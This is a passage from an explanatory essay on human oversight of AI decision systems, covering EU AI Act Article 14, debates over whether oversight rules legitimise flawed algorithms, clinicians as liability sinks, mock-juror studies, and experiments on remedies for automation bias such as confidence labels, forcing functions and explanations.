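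### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers often respond to such cases by requiring a person to supervise the system. The best-known rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who receives public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

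- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

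These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely by face or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Police and border agencies can be exempt if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A second person might not have helped Williams, because two people comparing the same still with the same photograph could easily make the same mistake. A second check would have been more useful if it had used other evidence, such as where Williams was when the theft took place.

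Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. A warning did not stop the students in Skitka's study from following false instructions, and training did not fully protect the physicians in the study by Qazi and colleagues. An organisation could fully meet this requirement and still have overseers who miss most errors.

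### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could disagree with the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

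Green first argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies require. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations of an algorithm's output do not reliably help. Green then argues that the policies give the public a false sense of security and make it easier to adopt systems that would otherwise look unacceptable. An agency that wants to use a doubtful risk score can point to the official who makes the final decision. If the score then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

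Green would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before using it, the agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This reverses the presumption in the Horizon cases.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price partly defend keeping people involved in automated decisions. They agree that lawmakers often add a person to a system without thinking about what that person is for. But besides correcting errors, they list several other things a person can do, such as give reasons for a decision, treat those it affects with dignity, slow down a process that would otherwise go too fast, or take over when the machine fails. An official who never makes a benefits algorithm more accurate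 may still be worth having if a claimant can explain a missed deadline to a person. Crootof and colleagues want the law to specify which of these jobs a person has and to provide the conditions for doing it.

Johann Laux offers a defence closer to the EU's rules in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and concludes that institutions should distrust them too, for example by having others review their decisions. Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that it requires risk management, suitable data and adequate accuracy in addition to the human oversight in Article 14, so a provider cannot excuse a bad system by adding a supervisor.

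Much of the disagreement is about what would happen without the overseer. If an agency would have to abandon a flawed algorithm unless it could promise human review, then accepting that promise allows the algorithm into use, as Green fears. If the agency would use the algorithm anyway, even an overseer who catches one error in five may be better than none, provided they don't add more errors than they remove. Both situations probably occur. Green's evidence that oversight often fails is stronger than his evidence that it persuades governments to adopt systems they would otherwise reject, because the text of a policy seldom shows what its makers would have done without oversight.

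### Clinicians as liability sinks

Someone whose main job is to answer for a system may take the blame for errors they could not have found. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. They argue that a clinician can draw legal liability away from an AI system's developers, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine.

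Their example is a system that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician can accept or override the recommendation, but may not know what data the developers used, or that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Yet guidance from NHS England makes the clinician responsible for the final decision. Judge Castel could fairly hold the lawyers in *Mata* responsible because they could have looked up the cases, but the clinician has no comparable way to check whether the recommendation is right.

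English law also makes the clinician the easiest person to sue. A patient who sues the developer for a defective product has to identify and prove the defect, which is expensive when nobody can fully explain how the system works. According to Lawton and colleagues, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears not to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. Under the Act, whether a product is defective also depends on its state when the manufacturer supplied it, so later updates are irrelevant. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence. The hospital usually pays, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence, but only after the clinician is found to be at fault. The clinician could in theory recover some of the money from the developer, unless the contract rules this out.

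Lawton and colleagues predict the liability sink from legal rules, and they do not cite a court case in which it happened to a clinician. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests. The law is changing in the EU, where a new directive counts software as a product. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but England is outside the EU.

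English courts may also be less harsh on doctors than this suggests. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) argues that a doctor is not automatically negligent for declining to follow a system that is more accurate than the average physician. Since *Bolam* (1957), the test has been whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also have a logical basis. Berz argues that doctors have a duty to rely on AI only when medical institutions have endorsed the tool and doctors have enough information to judge it. Other lawyers disagree. Michael Froomkin and colleagues, whom Berz quotes, expect malpractice law to require the use of diagnostic machines in some fields once they are demonstrably better than people.

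Berz also proposes that courts draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep or disclose information it controls. If a developer could not produce records of how its system reached a diagnosis, the court would count that against the developer. In the Horizon cases, missing information mostly hurt the people who could not get it.

### What patients and clinicians say about responsibility

Jones, Thornton and Wyatt (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical decision support*, analysed existing research on clinicians' trust in AI decision-support tools. Clinicians' reported concerns included the accuracy of the advice and their own legal position if a patient came to harm. A clinician can have either concern without the other. For example, one who thinks a tool is very accurate may still fear being held responsible on the rare occasion it is wrong.

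*Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) includes a questionnaire completed by 51 men with prostate cancer at a university hospital in Liège, Belgium. While 63% agreed that AI can provide an accurate diagnosis, only 45% wanted such a tool used in their own care. The 28 men who were unsure or unwilling were asked to rate nine possible concerns. Accountability for errors was a high concern for 48% and losing human contact for 52%, while inaccurate diagnosis was more often only a moderate concern.

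The team then interviewed 16 patients, alone or in groups, and 11 physicians. Patients insisted that a doctor should be responsible. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. Like the Swedish women, they forgave doctors' mistakes more readily than AI's. Koshmanova and colleagues connect this to doctors' ability to explain and answer for a decision. If that is right, patients want AI to be error-free partly because they want someone to hold to account.

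The physicians agreed that they would remain responsible, but pointed out that they do not control how the tools work. One radiologist said that if doctors still had to supervise everything and take responsibility, the software was "not worth the money". Another complained that it "will never say that it doesn't know". A tool that always gives an answer leaves the doctor to deal alone with uncertainty that another doctor could share with colleagues and the patient by saying "I am not sure".

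These interviews show what people at one hospital think is fair, and the interviewers asked them directly who should be responsible if AI contributed to an error. Patients elsewhere raise the issue too. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 interview studies with 528 participants and found six main themes. One was trust and accountability, which included unclear responsibility.

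### Mock jurors and missed findings

A radiologist who misses something that AI found may be in a worse legal position than one who worked without AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this with more than 1,300 members of the public, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Participants read about two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality, and decided each case as if they were jurors. The researchers varied what they told participants about AI.

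In the brain bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI, 50% when AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when AI had found it. According to Brown University, Bernstein thinks this might be because people often see AI as a kind of magic and assume it makes no mistakes.

Jurors could also reach these verdicts without believing that AI is infallible. Suppose a careful radiologist would have seen half of the bleeds that lead to lawsuits, and the AI flags 90% of those but only 40% of the rest. When the AI flags a bleed, the chance that a careful radiologist would have seen it rises from 50% to 69%. The flag is therefore evidence that the bleed was visible, even if the tool misses many bleeds. It also gives the radiologist a reason to look again.

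Jurors judging a radiologist who overruled an AI hear only about the case in which its flag was right. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of these along with 98 healthy scans. About 84% of its flags are then false alarms. A radiologist who does the job well will overrule most of the flags and will occasionally be wrong. A juror who does not know the false alarm rate may think the radiologist ignored a near-certain warning.

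Some participants learned the AI's false omission rate (the share of its all-clears that are wrong). When the AI had also missed the bleed, a third of them sided with the patient, compared with half of those who did not know the rate. Brown University attributes the difference to learning that AI is imperfect, but participants could equally have learned that the AI's all-clears are reliable. In the example above, only two of its 884 all-clears are wrong, and a juror who learns this may think the radiologist had excellent support for finding nothing. Bernstein also said that people who knew AI makes errors had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted it, which fits Brown's explanation better.

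A follow-up experiment suggests that jurors care about how the radiologist worked. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The AI was right and the radiologist wrong in both versions, so the difference suggests that participants did not blame the radiologist solely for contradicting a machine they presumed infallible.

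In Germany, judges rather than juries decide malpractice cases, and they rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) therefore tested German physicians as well as adults in Germany and the United States in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Their experiment repeated a 2020 American one, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and some of the same researchers ran both. In each scenario, an AI system recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

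| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (1,202) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults (1,358) | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians (248) | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Among the Americans, the AI's agreement made a difference of 0.42 points in the doctor's favor whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose made a difference of 0.29 points whether or not the AI agreed. Doctors were therefore judged most favorably when they gave the standard dose and the AI agreed. This explains one of the main findings of Tacconelli and colleagues, that participants judged accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice about equally. A doctor who rejected it lost the benefit of agreeing with the AI but gained the benefit of giving the standard dose.

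German physicians gave the AI's agreement at least as much weight, about half a point on average, although each group had only around 60 of them. Their expertise did not remove the advantage of agreeing with the AI. But every average in the table is above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants on the whole thought that even a doctor who gave a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice had acted as a reasonable doctor could.

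### Deferring to avoid blame

Doctors who expect such judgements have a reason to agree with AI regardless of its accuracy. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". Suppose a radiologist studies a scan that the AI has flagged and puts the chance of a bleed at one in 1,000, too low to justify another test on medical grounds. Overriding the AI on 1,000 such scans would miss one bleed, and three-quarters of the mock jurors would find against the radiologist. Ordering another scan every time would avoid that lawsuit but give 999 people a test they do not need. A radiologist who did so would be deferring to the AI to avoid legal blame, despite believing that 999 of its 1,000 flags were wrong.

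Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) observed this kind of pressure in a small experiment, reported in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. They had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and say who needed a follow-up scan. In three sessions, the radiologists saw results that supposedly came from AI programs, including false alarms on eight healthy patients. In two of those sessions, the researchers said the hospital would keep the AI's results in the patient's file, and in the other they said it would not.

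Without AI, the radiologists ordered unnecessary scans for 51.4% of the eight patients. They did so for 80.5% when the AI gave false alarms that would not be kept on file, and for 86.0% when the same alarms would be kept. Keeping the AI's results meant that someone could later discover that a radiologist had disagreed with it, but it gave the radiologists no reason to think the AI was more accurate.

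Keeping the AI's result on file had a much smaller effect than the false alarms themselves. The team analysed only five radiologists, so 5.5 percentage points is about two readings out of 40. When the AI wrongly cleared patients with cancer, radiologists missed 33.0% of cases if the result was kept on file and 26.7% if it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues also point out that nobody in the study risked a real lawsuit, so the pressure in a hospital could be greater.

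Clinicians describe the same pressure in interviews. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, they discussed software that flags patients at risk of suicide. Some feared that a family could sue them for responding to a flag too slowly or not at all, and they saw a flag differently from similar information in a patient's notes. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, psychiatrists and other doctors worried about what would happen if they disagreed with the software after talking to a patient and turned out to be wrong. But one psychiatrist said that a doctor who simply trusted the machine would also be at fault if the patient died.

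Fear of blame can make doctors ignore AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians about an imaginary system that recommends drug doses. Most said they would disregard the AI completely if it disagreed with them, because following it might increase their liability. Yet all ten worried that physicians would rely on it without thinking. The ten were predicting their own behaviour with a tool that did not exist, and people often expect others to be more easily led than themselves.

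Whether fear of liability pushes a doctor to follow or ignore an AI system may depend on what the doctor thinks a court will treat as normal. One of the ten physicians said that following the institution's guidelines "protects you from liability". While AI is new, a cautious doctor can stay safe by ignoring it and following the guidelines. Once a hospital routinely uses an AI system and records every recommendation, agreeing with it may be the cautious choice.

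## What brings trust back into line

Doctors who agree with an AI system to protect themselves legally may need different rules, but those who misjudge how often it is right may need only better information, a redesigned screen or some training. A good remedy would lead people to reject more of a system's wrong advice without rejecting more of its right advice. The second condition matters because some professionals already rely on AI too little. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment with dermatologists. They were wrong and the AI was right in 1,384 assessments, but they switched to the right answer in only 139 of them.

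In another 569 cases, the dermatologists were right and the AI was wrong, and they kept their answer in 487. Bad advice led them to abandon 82 right answers, while they passed up 1,245 chances to correct a mistake. General wariness of AI would have helped them very little.

### Showing how sure the system is

Many AI systems can score how likely each answer is to be right. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so about 95 of every 100 answers scored at 95% are right. The table compares three imaginary tools that each get 150 of 200 answers right.

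| Tool | Score shown | Answers with that score | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, two scores | 95% | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Calibrated, two scores | 55% | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| Miscalibrated | 95% | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Miscalibrated | 55% | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Calibrated, one score | 75% | 200 | 150 | 50 |

Suppose a user accepts every answer with a score of 95% and checks those with 55%. With the calibrated tool, the user accepts five errors and has a chance to catch the other 45. With the miscalibrated tool, the user checks just as many answers but accepts 25 errors. The tool that gives everything 75% is also calibrated, but its score doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

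In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten of the puzzles. The label suited the answer on eight puzzles (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one), was misleading on seven, and was medium on five. The AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label suited the answer, but by only 2 when the label was misleading.

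The high-confidence labels made people more likely to replace a right answer with the AI's wrong one, and the low-confidence labels made them more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right. Showing the AI's confidence therefore helps only if its low-confidence answers are mostly wrong.

The effect in this experiment is close to the best that such labels could achieve, because the suitable ones separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. In practice, answers with a calibrated score of 95% are still wrong about 5% of the time. Every participant saw labels, so the experiment didn't test whether labels are better than none, and some of the 18-point gap may come from differences between the puzzles. Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), so a company that wants satisfied customers may prefer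 to display high scores.

Confidence ratings have also helped physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was based on the average output of three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

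If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. But the average covers all six cases, so it doesn't show whether physicians also rejected some good recommendations. The traffic light probably helped more than the benchmark figure, which would have been a poor guide when half the recommendations were wrong. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because several models can make the same natural mistake.

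### Making people decide first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and think before they can accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. Depending on the condition, participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Other conditions showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or offered no AI. The researchers set the AI to identify the right ingredient 75% of the time.

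| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions made people follow wrong advice less often, but their accuracy over all questions hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also note that these forcing functions reduced reliance on correct suggestions.

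The same features could lower overall accuracy with a better system. If they always raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when the AI was right, the gains and losses would cancel out with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would fall by almost 4 points.

Participants found the forcing functions more complex than immediate suggestions. On average, they did not like the forcing functions significantly less, but those who enjoy demanding mental work did like them less, even though they gained the most from them. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing functions also take time. A 30-second wait per image would add 50 minutes to the day of a radiologist who reads 100 images.

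Later tests have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. Some had to look for assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and others did both or neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not add to mental load, but participants found the what-if questions more helpful. A company that relied on user feedback could easily choose the less effective prompt. Combining the two brought no clear extra benefit and may have done harm.

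According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Having people decide before they see advice may also make good advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions made doctors more accurate if they came before the doctors had formed their own hypotheses, but hardly helped afterwards.

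### Asking doctors to judge the AI's list

A hospital could show doctors the AI's advice and ask whether they think it is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 cases based on real patients, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses from AI Monshin, a system that more than 1,400 Japanese medical facilities use. The physicians had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. Ten of them also had to say whether the AI's list contained the right diagnosis, which it did in half of the cases.

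The question did not help. The physicians who answered it made the right diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others. The researchers had planned the study to detect an improvement of 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 points worse to 4 points better, so even this small study is evidence against a 15-point improvement.

The physicians recognised 87 of the 100 lists that contained the right diagnosis, but they also accepted 64 of the 100 that did not. They were right about 123 of the 200 lists, compared with 100 if they had accepted every list. Their own diagnoses were right in 54.5% of cases when they judged the list correctly and 20.8% when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that teaching doctors to judge the list better might improve their diagnoses. But diagnosing correctly could also help doctors judge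 the list, since a doctor who knows what is wrong with a patient can easily tell whether the list includes it.

The question may even have increased overtrust. When the physicians later estimated the system's accuracy, the typical answer was 72.5% among those who had judged the lists and 45% among those who had not. With ten people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. But the first group had said "yes" to 151 of 200 lists, which may have persuaded some of them that the system was usually right.

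Nobody had told the physicians how accurate the system was or where it tended to fail, so they had little to base their judgements on. The other ten may have silently asked themselves the same question. Because the researchers did not ask them about the lists, the study can't show whether the question changed how much right or wrong advice physicians accepted.

### Explanations that make checking easier

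An explanation can help people find an error, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources made them less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, though explanations increased acceptance of right answers more.

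Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, and those questions may have differed in other ways. Sources are more practical to add, but they help only if they are real and relevant. The citations that ChatGPT gave Schwartz looked like sources. If each had included a link, he could have quickly found out that the cited decision did not exist.

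Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task alone. They tested this with mazes in which an AI suggested an exit and sometimes highlighted a path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

The highlighted path led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Overall accuracy also rose in the largest mazes, so rejecting wrong suggestions must have helped more than any rejection of right ones hurt. Written directions such as "left, left, up" worked no better than no explanation, probably because they took more effort to follow. But every wrong suggestion in these mazes came with a visible mistake, whereas a chatbot can give a wrong diagnosis with supporting statements that all sound plausible.

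Spitzer and colleagues tested explanations on 101 radiologists in the United States, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a list of five with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was itself correct. The figures for the list refer to its first diagnosis.

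| Advice | GPT-4 right | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. Yet radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They did better partly because they accepted more correct advice and partly because the advice they received was more accurate. When Spitzer and colleagues limited the analysis to cases in which all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

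The list of five led radiologists to follow far more wrong advice. The researchers suggest that a list can seem complete and so discourage doctors from considering anything else. AI Monshin's lists of ten may have had the same effect on the Japanese physicians. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that explanations had less consistent effects than whether the AI was right and what clinicians already thought of AI.

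### Training and AI literacy

Knowing more about AI in general does not necessarily help people judge their work with it. *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2026) tested 246 people who used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching people about AI makes them worse judges. People with more knowledge may, for instance, have had more good experiences with AI.

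Neither trial by Qazi and colleagues included untrained physicians, so they can't show what training adds. Medical schools are now trying shorter courses. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then worked with a chatbot. To measure the lecture's effect, researchers would need to compare students who heard it with students who did not.

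One experiment gives some support for letting people see a system fail during training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people diagnosed faults in a simulated process control system with help from an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. People who check correct advice can still accept it, so the main drawback is the extra time. But 24 people are too few to estimate how many wrong decisions such training would prevent.

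Training that corrects people's beliefs may also leave their behaviour unchanged. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. This did not detectably depend on how reliable they thought the AI was. So persuading them that the AI made mistakes might not have been enough, unless they also learned to test its classification against the patients' results.

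### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

ChatGPT and similar products display a short notice that the system can make mistakes. The notice addresses the belief in infallibility more directly than a confidence score or a forced delay does, because anyone who believes it can no longer think the system is infallible. But it doesn't include an error rate, so a person who expects one mistake in a million answers can agree with it and still check nothing. It also appears beside both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong.

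*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three interventions, including a disclaimer, on 400 online participants. Participants answered reasoning and estimation questions alone, then again with a language model's advice. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally did not make reliance more appropriate, which suggests that people also turned down good advice.

A warning may work better if it appears only when someone is trusting a system too much. Sakamoto and colleagues describe research with a drone simulator that alerted people who kept relying on an AI after its accuracy had dropped. The alerts reduced their overtrust and improved their performance. To do the same, a hospital would need to detect a drop in accuracy while doctors were still making decisions, but it may not learn the right diagnosis until weeks later.

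### Tests on volunteers and professionals

Researchers have tested doctors with confidence ratings, explanations and questions about the AI's list. The main evidence on forcing functions, disclaimers and practice with errors comes from online or laboratory participants. Even the doctors worked on written cases with no patient at risk, so none of these experiments shows how a remedy affects everyday work.

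The results could differ in everyday work. The physicians in the trials by Qazi and colleagues and in the Japanese study received wrong advice in up to half of their cases. With a more accurate system, rejecting right advice would matter more. Doctors who pay attention to a traffic light for six cases may also stop doing so over thousands.

Researchers also seldom measure enough to explain why a remedy worked. Of the 57 healthcare studies of trust that Strong and colleagues found, only 11 reported that clinicians' trust matched what the AI could do. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only five studies that measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together. A hospital could add to this evidence by introducing a display of the AI's confidence in some departments before others. It could ask doctors how often they expect the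 AI to be wrong, and count both the AI errors they correct and the times they override correct advice.
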